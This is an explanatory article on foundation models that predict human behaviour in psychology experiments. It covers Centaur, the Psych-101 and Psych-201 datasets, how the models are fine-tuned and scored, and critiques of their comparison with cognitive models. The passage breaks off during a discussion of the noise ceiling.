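# Foundation models of human cognition trained to predict behavior in psychology experiments

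## Models of human behavior before language models

A foundation model of human cognition is a computer model that predicts what people will do in many different psychology experiments. Older models of behavior each cover one kind of experiment. Researchers build a foundation model of cognition by further training a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, on written records of participants' choices. The best known is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). Its training dataset, Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices from 160 experiments.

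A psychologist could try out an experiment on a foundation model of human cognition before paying people to take part. Such a model is also relevant to the old scientific goal of explaining how the mind works across tasks with a single theory. Because the model is trained on human choices, it also raises the question of whether a system that predicts what people choose represents what they want. Understanding these issues requires some knowledge of how psychologists modeled choices before language models, since they still score the new models by the old method.

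### Two slot machines

In a two-armed bandit task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each play gives 1 point or nothing, and the participant does not know how often either machine gives a point. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) works through a version in which one machine gives a point on 20% of plays, the other on 80%, and a participant plays 1,000 times. The participant has to find the better machine from the results alone, which means sometimes trying the one that looks worse.

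Trial-by-trial data record every choice a participant made, along with what they saw before it and the outcome after it. The final score alone omits this sequence, which can distinguish two people who choose machine A equally often for different reasons. One switches after every loss, while the other ignores single losses and goes by long-run results.

A cognitive model is a small set of equations, written by researchers, that states how people produce choices in one kind of task. Given the history so far, it assigns a probability to each option on the next trial. A standard one for bandits combines a learning rule named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner with a choice rule, the softmax. The learner keeps a running value for each machine, roughly the payoff it expects there. After each play it updates the value of the machine it played:

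new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what came and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap goes into the new value. At α = 1 only the latest outcome counts, and near 0 the learner hardly learns. The softmax then turns the two current values, a for machine A and b for machine B, into a probability:

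P(A) = e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-valued machine more often.

For example, suppose both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5. The values are equal on the first trial, so each machine has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. If the participant plays A and wins 1 point, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model adds half of this error to A's value, raising it to 0.75, and leaves B's at 0.5. On the next trial, the softmax gives A a probability of about 0.65 and B about 0.35.

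Then the participant chooses, and the model gets a score. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, averaged over choices. Lower is better. If the person plays A again, the NLL for that trial is −ln 0.65, about 0.43. If the person switches to B, it is about 1.05. A model that guesses, giving each machine 0.5, scores 0.69 either way. Here is a short session in which the participant stays with A, loses, and then switches:

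| Trial | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Choice | Reward | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | A | 0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.42 | B | 1 | 0.55 |

The average is 0.56, somewhat better than guessing.

A model that gives every option equal probability scores at the chance level, which is the natural logarithm of the number of options, or 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. An NLL of 0.9 is therefore worse than chance in a task with two options but better than chance in a task with four. A model can score worse than chance because the NLL rises steeply when the model is confident and wrong. If it gives only 1% probability to the choice a person makes, the NLL for that trial is 4.6. People are partly inconsistent, so even a very good model's NLL stays well above zero in most tasks.

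Researchers don't know a participant's α and β beforehand, so they search for the values that minimize the NLL on the recorded choices. This can lead to overfitting, in which a model with enough free parameters fits the noise in one dataset and predicts new data poorly. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" that has one parameter for each choice, set to the choice itself. It fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices. To guard against overfitting, researchers score the model on held-out data, which was not used for fitting.

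Researchers can also use held-out scores to compare rival hypotheses. People might not track values at all and simply repeat whatever won and abandon whatever lost, or they might tend to repeat their recent choices regardless of the payoff. Each hypothesis has its own equations and its own NLL. Psychologists can also interpret the parameters, and ask, for example, whether patients with schizophrenia have a different learning rate from other people. But the equations apply only to a narrow range of tasks. The Rescorla–Wagner learner can't predict what people will do when they must remember a list of letters or reason through a syllogism.

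### One theory for many tasks

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is among the most influential models of human behavior. It holds that people weighing a gamble replace each payoff with a subjective value, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain, and each probability with a weight that exaggerates small chances. They then multiply each value by its weight, add the results, and tend to prefer the gamble with the larger total. As Binz and colleagues point out, the theory does not explain how people learn, plan or explore.

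In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people search memory serially or in parallel. He thought the individual experiments were excellent, but doubted that thirty more years of them would add up to a science of the mind, because later papers used so little of what earlier ones had found.

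In the same essay, Newell argued that predicting what a person will do in an experiment requires knowing their goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed mechanisms by which they process information. From these one can work out which methods the person could use, and from the method, what they will do. Newell also warned against averaging over people who use different methods, because the average can show a smooth regularity that is true of none of them. Both points are especially relevant when a single model is trained on data from thousands of people.

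One remedy Newell proposed, according to a 2015 post on the blog Mind Hacks, was to build a single program that could perform all mental tasks. He spent much of his later work on this idea. His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* argued for it at length, with a program called Soar as the example. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) lists what Soar had to cover: typing from a written text, arithmetic puzzles with letters for digits, syllogisms, understanding instructions, and the stages by which children come to understand a balance beam. Newell admitted that Soar treated some of these in more depth than others. He offered it as a demonstration that unified theories were possible, and wanted several competing attempts.

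Soar and ACT-R, a similar program that the psychologist John Anderson developed, are both cognitive architectures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines an architecture as the memory systems, data formats and processes that stay the same across tasks. Both programs have a working memory for the current situation and goals, a store of facts, and a store of rules for what to do in different situations. On each cycle, which corresponds to about 50 milliseconds in a person, the program selects an action that suits the contents of working memory and carries it out, which changes those contents for the next cycle. Long chains of these steps are supposed to produce planning and language without a special module for either. ACT-R's developers aimed mainly to model people, while Soar's aimed mainly to build capable artificial agents.

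*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argued that Newell had not answered the difficulties that beset psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. It also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A working computer program has to settle many details that the theory leaves open, so it is hard to tell which parts of the program's behavior count as evidence about the theory. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, write that a comprehensive account remains elusive because each new type of experiment has typically needed new model components. Training models on data seemed to offer a way around this last problem.

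### Letting a network find the equations

A neural network can replace the equations in a cognitive model. Researchers give it the history of a task and adjust its parameters until the choice probabilities it outputs match what people did. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, did this for a bandit task with four machines, and their network predicted people's choices better than two explicit cognitive models. The network was hard to interpret, so they used the cognitive models to describe what it was doing.

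*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) studied how people choose between gambles. It treated a theory of choice as a function that takes in two gambles and returns the probability that a person picks the first. Searching the vast space of such functions takes a lot of data, but the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 choice problems. The paper's dataset, choices13k, has more than 13,000, and the main analysis used 9,831 of them.

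They trained a series of networks with progressively fewer restrictions and measured how often each one correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose. A network that could learn only how people value payoffs was correct on 81.4% of problems. One that could also learn how people weigh probabilities, and so had the form of prospect theory, reached 82.3%. A network with no restrictions reached 84.8%. The largest gain in predictive accuracy came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble on its own, because the value they place on a gamble depends partly on the alternative.

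Peterson and colleagues then wrote a readable model with two value curves, two weighting curves and a rule for mixing them according to the problem. It scored 84.2%, nearly as high as the unrestricted network, which had served as a target for theorists. But the networks needed a lot of data to outperform hand-written theories, which still beat them on datasets the size of earlier experiments.

The large network trained on choices13k, however, learned the habits of a particular group of participants along with general patterns in risky choice. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested networks trained on choices13k against choices that people had made in a laboratory. For the unrestricted design of Peterson and colleagues, the mean squared error rose from 0.0133 on new problems from choices13k to 0.0201 on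 the laboratory test set, compared with 0.0053 for a network fitted to laboratory data. Choices13k came from online workers, whose answers were noisier, especially when one gamble was plainly better. A model that added guessing and noise to the laboratory network accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

### The first conversion of a language model

Unlike all these networks, which took in numbers in a format built for one task, a language model takes in text. It is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, which again means lowering the NLL, now computed over tokens instead of choices. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model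 into an assistant, a reasoning model or a vision model. According to Peters (2025), in the lecture *Computational Cognitive Science*, Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, then on example responses and on people's preferences among answers. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data.

If a bandit task and the plays so far are described in words, a language model can predict which machine a person will choose next by predicting the next token. Binz and Schulz (2023) were the first to build a cognitive model this way, in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They called the model CENTaUR, a name later reused for the 2025 model, which was trained on far more experiments.

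The researchers wrote out each trial as text, ran it through LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, and recorded the activations of the final layer, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. They left LLaMA unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to these numbers, one of the simplest ways to turn them into a choice probability. They did this for choices13k and for the horizon task, a two-armed bandit in which the number of remaining plays varies, which changes the value of exploring.

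Binz and Schulz report negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) summed over all choices. Averaged over the 67,200 choices in the horizon task, the NLL was 0.69 for LLaMA without the added layer, which is chance level, 0.43 for the best cognitive model, and 0.39 for CENTaUR. On choices13k, CENTaUR's total NLL was about 3% lower than that of BEAST, a cognitive model in which people combine a gamble's average payoff with a few mental simulations of how it might turn out. When CENTaUR played the horizon task, it lost about as many points to poor choices as people did, while LLaMA without the added layer lost three times as many.

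CENTaUR's lead over the cognitive model shrank when both models were adjusted separately for each of the 60 participants. In the horizon task, CENTaUR then scored 0.356 per choice and the cognitive model 0.360. Much of the original gap therefore came from using one set of parameters for everyone, which hurt the smaller cognitive model more.

Binz and Schulz went beyond Peterson's networks by testing CENTaUR on a third task, from which it had seen no data. Participants chose between an option with stated odds and one they knew only from a list of past outcomes. CENTaUR scored about 0.52 per choice, where lower is better, compared with 0.69 for guessing and 0.73 for plain LLaMA. It also showed the bias that the original experimenters had found in people, who rely on the option with stated odds and neglect the other. The new task was fairly close to the training tasks, since it combines the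 described gambles of choices13k with the experienced payoffs of the horizon task, but no cognitive model for either task could have read the new instructions. Binz and Schulz conjectured that with enough tasks in the training set, the same approach should in principle extend to any task left out of it.

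## Turning experiments into text and training on them

To test that conjecture, Binz and colleagues needed far more than two tasks, all in a format that one model could process. They built Psych-101 by writing out 160 psychology experiments as ordinary text, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts to produce Centaur.

### From laboratory record to transcript

A laboratory typically stores a session as a table with one row per trial. Suppose that the participant in the three-trial session above pressed J to play machine A and F to play machine B. The record might look like this:

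| Participant | Trial | Key | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | J | 1 |
| 17 | 2 | J | 0 |
| 17 | 3 | F | 1 |

These rows leave out the instructions, so a reader could not work out what J and F stand for or why anyone would press them. To make a transcript, a researcher writes a script that starts with the instructions and turns each row into a sentence. In the format of Psych-101, this session would come out roughly as follows:

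```
There are two slot machines in this game, J and F. On each turn
you play one of them by pressing its key, and it gives you 1 point
or nothing. Try to earn as many points as you can.
```

You press <<J>> and get 1 point.
You press <<J>> and get 0 points.
You press <<F>> and get 1 point.
```

The double angle brackets enclose the participant's responses. The text outside them describes what the participant saw, such as the instructions and the outcome of each play. Each transcript contains one participant's complete session, so a model predicting the 200th choice can use the previous 199.

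Binz and colleagues converted the experiments to text by hand. They kept the instructions as close to the originals as they could, simplified them in places, and aimed for a maximum of about 32,768 tokens per transcript. Oh and Gobet, who later trained their own models on Psych-101, report a median transcript length of 4,183 tokens and a maximum of 44,599.

The same format works for tasks that have little in common with slot machines. Psych-101 sorts its experiments into six families:

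| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandits | Play slot machines repeatedly and find out which pays better |
| Decision-making | Choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and 3 points for certain |
| Memory | Watch a stream of letters and report whether each matches the one two places earlier |
| Supervised learning | Predict rain or sunshine from a set of cards, and get the right answer after each guess |
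| Markov decision processes, in which a choice affects the next situation | Pick a spaceship, land on one of two planets, and ask an alien there for treasure |
| Miscellaneous | Pick the odd one out of three objects |

### What Psych-101 contains and leaves out

Binz and colleagues used only experiments with public trial-by-trial data that they could put into text without losing much information, and they tried to cover a broad range of domains. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, or about 178 choices per person. It has about 254 million tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 60,000 times as much text.

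The text requirement excludes many psychology experiments. A transcript can replace a picture of a card with "card 3" if it only matters which card it was, but an experiment in which people compare photographs of faces would lose most of its content as text. The published sample transcripts also record which key a participant pressed but not how long they took, although psychologists often use response times to study how people decide.

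Binz and colleagues acknowledge further biases. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, with little on language, social psychology or economic games. Some studies are cross-cultural, but the participants come mainly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. A model trained on these data could learn this population's habits as if they were features of human cognition, much as the networks trained on choices13k learned the noisy answers of online workers.

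Psych-101 also has little information about individuals. Its transcripts generally omit age, personality and income, so the model has to infer what a participant is like from their choices so far. Oh and Gobet point out that the dataset does not follow any individual from one experiment to another. It therefore can't show, for example, whether people who avoid risky gambles also explore less when playing slot machines.

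Binz and colleagues left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data so that they could later test Centaur on a domain new to it. In each remaining experiment, they trained on 90% of the participants and kept the other 10% for testing.

### Counting only the human responses

Llama is usually trained to predict every token of a text, with each token counting toward the loss (the number that training tries to reduce). If the researchers had trained it this way on the slot-machine example, most of the loss would have come from the wording of the instructions and from phrases such as "and get". The model would also have learned to predict the payouts, which depend on how the experimenter programmed the machines and not on the participant.

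Binz and colleagues instead masked the loss, which means that they counted only the tokens of human responses:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(response | all the text before it)

Here N is the number of responses, and the sum is over all of them. Training the model to predict only the responses considerably changes what it learns, since they make up only about 4% of the tokens in Psych-101, assuming one token each. The model still receives the instructions and payouts as input, and they can affect its predictions, but it isn't trained to predict them.

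The masked loss is the same as the NLL psychologists use to score cognitive models. In the three-trial session, the Rescorla–Wagner learner assigned the participant's choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.58, for an average NLL of 0.56. If Llama assigned the same probabilities to the letters inside the brackets, its loss on this transcript would also be 0.56. The main difference is that Llama spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so it also has to learn that J and F are the only sensible continuations.

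A training step begins by running a transcript through the network, which gives a probability for every response. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how a small change to each trainable parameter would affect the loss. After 32 transcripts, the training program combines these results and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The transcripts always contain the person's real earlier choices, even those Centaur gave a low probability, so during training it never has to continue from its own wrong predictions.

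Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on a single pass through the data, which took five days on one A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. With one transcript per participant and 32 transcripts per update, this comes to about 1,700 updates. They also tried training for longer but found that it led to overfitting. Oh and Gobet note that the published training script specifies five passes rather than one, and suggest that the released model is an early checkpoint, saved partway through a longer run.

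### Small adapters on a frozen model

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which doesn't fit on one A100. Binz and colleagues used quantized low-rank adaptation (QLoRA), which stores each original parameter in four bits. Each parameter can then take only 16 values, but the model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes. Four bits are too coarse for the tiny changes that training makes, so the method freezes these parameters and trains only new ones, stored at higher precision.

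The new parameters form low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices attached to the frozen layers. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a large matrix of parameters, W. With an adapter, its output Y becomes:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

The first term is the frozen layer's output. The second is a correction, in which L₁ and L₂ are the trainable matrices and α is a fixed number that sets the correction's strength (unrelated to the learning rate α in the Rescorla–Wagner rule). If the layer takes in h numbers and outputs o numbers, then W is an h × o matrix, L₁ is h × r and L₂ is r × o, where r is the rank of the adapter. In Centaur r is 8, so L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and L₂ expands them to the size of the output. The correction is therefore always a weighted sum of the eight rows of L₂, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the layer.

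This saves a great many parameters. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs:

- W has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 frozen parameters.
- L₁ and L₂ each have 8,192 × 8 = 65,536, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters.

The adapter is thus about 0.20% of the size of the layer. Binz and colleagues report 0.15% for the whole model, which is lower because an adapter's relative size falls as the layer grows, and most of Llama's parameters are in larger layers. A layer of 8,192 by 28,672, for instance, has about 235 million frozen parameters and an adapter with 294,912, or 0.13%.

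Even so, 0.15% of 70 billion is about 105 million trainable parameters, or roughly ten for every choice in Psych-101. A typical cognitive model has only a few parameters in total, so overfitting is a much greater danger here.

The adapters also distinguish Centaur from its 2023 namesake, whose added regression could use only information already in the final layer. Centaur has adapters in the attention and feedforward parts of every layer, so fine-tuning can change how the model processes the transcript.

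### Psych-201

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 3.5 times as many participants. It has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. They put out a public call on social media, and researchers submitted their own datasets in the same bracketed format. A light review checked the submissions for formatting errors and obvious bugs.

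About a third of the added studies are again about learning from rewards, but many cover topics that Psych-101 neglected, including language, moral dilemmas, economic games, attention and perception. In one of the new tasks, participants see a string of letters and press E if it is an English word and R if it isn't. In the sample transcript, a participant mistakenly presses R for "seaplane", and a model scores well on this trial if it gives a high probability to that mistake rather than to the correct answer.

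Psych-201 also includes studies of children and adolescents and more cross-cultural research. It comes with participant information such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. In principle, a model could use this to learn how different kinds of people behave, but adding it to the prompts of existing language models barely changed the accuracy of their predictions. As in Psych-101, no participant appears in more than one experiment, according to Oh and Gobet.

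The 2026 paper used Psych-201 to evaluate existing models, not to train a new Centaur. Anyone who trains a model on all of Psych-201 will need new tests of generalization, because the dataset's study list includes all nine experiments that Binz and colleagues used to check whether Centaur could predict behavior in tasks outside its training data, among them the one on logical reasoning.

### Related models

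Binz and colleagues also trained Minitaur, a smaller model that runs on Google Colab's free processors. They trained it in the same way as Centaur but started from Llama 3.1 8B. They recommend it for trying out ideas, because it predicts behavior well in experiments close to the training data but less reliably in unfamiliar ones.

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101, using the same masked loss and the same split between training and test participants. They started from Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo models and kept the frozen parameters at 16 bits. To find out what limits accuracy, they also varied the rank of the adapters from 4 to 64 and the share of the data from one sixteenth to all of it. Model size made little difference to accuracy on participants left out of training.

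Comparisons between the families are harder to interpret because some models can't take in a whole session. Three SmolLM models, including the two smallest, are limited to 8,192 tokens, which cuts off 25% of the trials in Psych-101. The smaller OLMo model is limited to 4,096 tokens and loses almost 40%. Oh and Gobet therefore base their main conclusions on the Llama and Qwen models, which lose 2.5%.

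Other groups also fine-tuned models on human behavior but used different data. In *Be.FM*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on economic games, personality surveys and economics papers. For the games, which come from the online platform MobLab, Oh and Gobet list 82,057 observations from 68,779 players. This is little more than one observation per person, compared with 178 in Psych-101. Such data show a lot about how a population varies but very little about how one person's choices develop over a session. The team has since released Be.FM 1.5, which adds adapters to Llama 3.3 70B.

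*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared 20 models on how well they predict individual responses and how well they reproduce the spread of responses in a population. A model that predicts the average answer for everyone can do fairly well on the first measure and badly on the second. General-purpose language models tended to be better at predicting the population's average but to underestimate how much people differ. Models trained on behavioral data preserved more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individual responses. Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on diverse behavioral data could improve both at once.

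Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Socrates on survey experiments in the social sciences. Oh and Gobet describe its dataset as 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, or about seven per person. Each example combines a description of the respondent, the material they saw, the question and their answer. Kolluri and colleagues updated all the model's parameters and compared several training methods. One trained the model to imitate the answers, and another added explanations of each answer that a separate language model had written after the fact. A third used pairs of answers to the same question from people with different demographic backgrounds, and the model trained this way predicted individual responses more accurately than the one trained by imitation.

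HumanLLM, which Lei and colleagues built in 2026, aims to predict how a particular person will behave, using data from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon instead of experiments. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters, then averaged them with those of the original model. Online posts cover far more of life than laboratory tasks do, but they lack the record an experiment provides of which options a person had and what they saw beforehand.

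Another approach is to give the model a detailed psychological profile. The Large Behavioral Model in *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) uses a person's results on a battery of psychological tests to predict what they will do in a strategic dilemma. Fine-tuning on a proprietary dataset made it more accurate in new scenarios than the Llama 3.1 8B assistant it started from. Given only the Big Five personality traits, it performed about as well as leading general-purpose models.

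### Rewarding good predictions

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a different training method on a familiar dataset, choices13k. They wanted the model to write out some reasoning before each prediction. Choices13k contains no such reasoning to imitate, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

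In one problem, participants could take $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble. For each problem like this, the model, an assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B, writes 12 answers, each with reasoning followed by a predicted percentage for each option. The main part of the reward is:

reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

An answer that predicts 60% for the gamble earns 0.89, and one that predicts 30% earns 0.59. An answer whose percentages don't add up to 100 earns nothing for accuracy, and following the required format earns a small bonus. The training program then compares each reward with the average of the 12 rewards. If the average is 0.80, the first answer is 0.09 above it, so that answer and the reasoning that led to it become more likely. The second is 0.21 below, so it becomes less likely.

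Zhu and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with Centaur's masked loss, using the same starting model, the same data and adapters of rank 32. For the masked loss, they put the group percentages inside the brackets instead of one person's choice. The loss is slightly ill-suited to percentages because next-token training treats numbers as text. If the right answer is 71, nothing built into the loss favors 70 over 12, whereas the reward depends on the numerical distance.

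The three methods predicted about equally well. On 1,462 new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0148 for reinforcement learning, 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0155 for the masked loss, and none of the differences was statistically significant. All three did worse than the best network from Peterson and colleagues, which took the payoffs and probabilities as numbers and had a reported error of 0.0113. Reinforcement learning also needed much more computation. Oh and Gobet report that it took about 80 hours on four H100 processors, compared with about 5 hours on one A100 for the other methods. Its advantage is that it produces written reasoning, which researchers can search for ideas about how people choose.

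The main models compare as follows:

| Model | Starting model | Training data | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Psych-101 | Masked loss, adapters of rank 8 |
| Minitaur | Llama 3.1 8B | Psych-101 | Same as Centaur |
| Oh and Gobet | 14 base models, 135 million to 14 billion parameters | Psych-101 | Masked loss, adapters of rank 4 to 64 |
| Be.FM | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B assistants | Economic games, personality surveys, economics papers | Adapters |
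| Socrates | Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B assistants | 210 survey experiments | All parameters; imitation or pairs of answers |
| HumanLLM | Five models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Posts and reviews from four websites | All parameters, then averaged with the original |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B assistant | choices13k | Adapters of rank 32; reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning |

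The choice of starting model may also matter. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that, before any training on behavioral data, base models predict the responses in Psych-201 better than the assistants made from them. Oh and Gobet cite this result as a reason for using base models. Be.FM, Socrates and the model of Zhu and colleagues all began as assistants, which can follow instructions and write out reasoning but may resemble people less than base models do.

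## Predicting people the model has not seen

The main test of Centaur used the 10% of participants whom Binz and colleagues had left out of training in each experiment. For every test participant, Centaur had already trained on data from about nine others who did the same experiment.

As in training, Centaur predicts each response from the instructions and the participant's real earlier choices, and each participant has a separate transcript.

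### The size of the gain

The test covered 992,867 responses. The comparison models were Llama without fine-tuning and a set of 14 cognitive and statistical models, each fitted to the kind of task it was meant for. Raising *e* to the power of minus the NLL converts each score into a typical probability:

| Model | NLL | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
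| Cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Because the NLL averages logarithms, these percentages are geometric means, and a few confident mistakes lower them a lot. They are not success rates, since a model that gave 64% to the chosen option on every trial of a two-option task would predict every choice correctly.

Centaur's gain over the cognitive models is about seven percentage points on a typical choice. Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by the spread of the individual scores, is 0.18 for this comparison and 0.20 for the one with Llama, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. The advantage grows over a session because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. With the reported average difference of 0.13 in log-likelihood per choice, Centaur would give a sequence of 178 choices (the average per person in Psych-101)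 a probability about ten billion times as high as the cognitive models would.

The significance tests add little, because with almost a million responses even a trivial difference would give a tiny P value. The tests also treated every response as independent, although many came from the same person.

The improvement over Llama seems to come from the behavioral data rather than from further training in general. Binz and colleagues tried three other fine-tuned versions of Llama, built for following instructions, for reasoning, and for a mix of uses including role-play, and none predicted people better than the base model. Oh and Gobet found that even Be.FM, which was trained on economic games, did slightly worse on Psych-101 than the base model of the same size, with an average NLL of 0.99 against 0.92. But Be.FM was built on an assistant model, which may explain some of the difference.

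Another worry is that Llama was already trained on the experiments, since their data are public. The researchers checked for this with LogProber, which measures how quickly a text becomes easy for the model to predict. A memorized text becomes easy within a few tokens. No experiment crossed the threshold for suspicion, but the check used only the text before the first human choice, so it is good evidence that Llama had not memorized the instructions and weaker evidence that it had not memorized the choices.

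### How strong the cognitive models were

Averages over responses hide large differences between tasks. Oh and Gobet put the published scores on a common scale:

score = (ln k − NLL) / ln k

Here k is the number of options, so a model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table covers the 34 experiments that have both a cognitive model and a fixed number of options:

| Family | Experiments | Cognitive models | Centaur |
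|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 8 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Markov decision processes | 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Supervised learning | 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Multi-armed bandits | 12 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All | 34 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Centaur's lead is fairly small in bandit tasks. The baseline for most of these was an extended Rescorla–Wagner learner, with separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

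The *Nature* article reports that Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one experiment. The results table in the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), shows two exceptions, a test of grammar judgement (1.41 for the cognitive model and 1.44 for Centaur, where lower is better) and the horizon task (0.36 and 0.40). *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also found that a Rescorla–Wagner model predicted people in the horizon task about as well as Centaur did. That model was fitted to only 25 participants and tested on six.

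Some of the other baselines were weak. On choices13k, a version of prospect theory scored 0.66, barely better than guessing (0.69), while Centaur scored 0.43. Yet the 2023 CENTaUR had beaten BEAST, another theory of risky choice, by only about 3% on the same dataset. In the gardening task, where participants accept or reject one item after another, the baseline scored 0.91, worse than guessing.

For six tasks, including three tests of memory, the "cognitive model" was a table of how often people give each response when a particular response is correct. One of the six is the go/no-go task, in which participants press a key for some stimuli and do nothing for others. Oh and Gobet point out that the transcripts record a response only when the participant pressed the key, so there is nothing to predict. The task still counts as a win for Centaur, which scored 0.00 to the table's 0.08.

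One model still predicted people well across all these tasks. But its average lead of 0.13 depends on the baselines used, and a specialist might have chosen stronger ones for some tasks.

### One set of parameters for everyone

The more serious objection is that Binz and colleagues estimated a single set of parameters for each cognitive model from all the training participants and used those parameters for every test participant. A bandit model therefore had the same learning rate for everyone. Namazova and colleagues followed this procedure for consistency but noted that it puts traditional models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person and test it on other trials from the same person.

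The disadvantage can be large. Suppose that in a task with two machines, half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. If a model's only parameter is the probability of repeating, the best single value for everyone is 50%. With that value, the model scores 0.69, no better than guessing. The same model scores 0.33 when fitted to each person separately.

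A model that reads the session so far can get most of this benefit without any fitting. It starts by giving a repetition a probability of 50%. After one repetition, the odds are 9 to 1 that this participant is a repeater, so the probability of another repetition is 82%. After two, it is 89%. Such a model would predict much better than the shared-parameter version, even though both are built on the same assumptions about how people choose.

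Centaur can adapt in this way because its input includes the whole session. Binz and colleagues present this as a strength in the preprint, writing that to predict well, Centaur has to make inferences about the person behind the choices. A Rescorla–Wagner learner also changes during a session, but only in the values it assigns to the machines, while its learning rate and inverse temperature stay fixed.

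Binz and colleagues wanted to predict people outside the training data, and a researcher can't estimate a new person's parameters before that person has made any choices. This justifies using shared parameters at the start of a session, but not at trial 200, when the researcher could have re-estimated them from the previous 199 choices. A cognitive model updated after every trial would be a fairer comparison because it would have the same information as Centaur.

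Evidence on how much individual fitting matters is mixed. In 2023, Binz and Schulz found that the gap between their earlier model, CENTaUR, and the cognitive model in the horizon task almost disappeared once they adjusted both to each participant.

The *Nature* article also includes one experiment in which Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models person by person. Participants chose between two products using four expert ratings. The researchers compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. Centaur scored 72.5, while the three strategies from the original study all scored above 181. But only the amount of noise in these strategies could vary between people. The weight given to each expert was fixed, so the strategies couldn't capture someone who trusted the experts in an unusual way. The researchers later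 built a model that matched Centaur.

### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.44 is hard to judge without knowing the lowest possible score. People are partly inconsistent, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Researchers can estimate it when many people answer exactly the same question, or when one person answers it several times.

In the choices13k problem described earlier, about 71% of participants took the gamble over a certain $27. A model that makes the same prediction for everybody can do no better than to give the gamble 71%. Its average NLL will then be:

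−(0.71 × ln 0.71 + 0.29 × ln 0.29) ≈ 0.60

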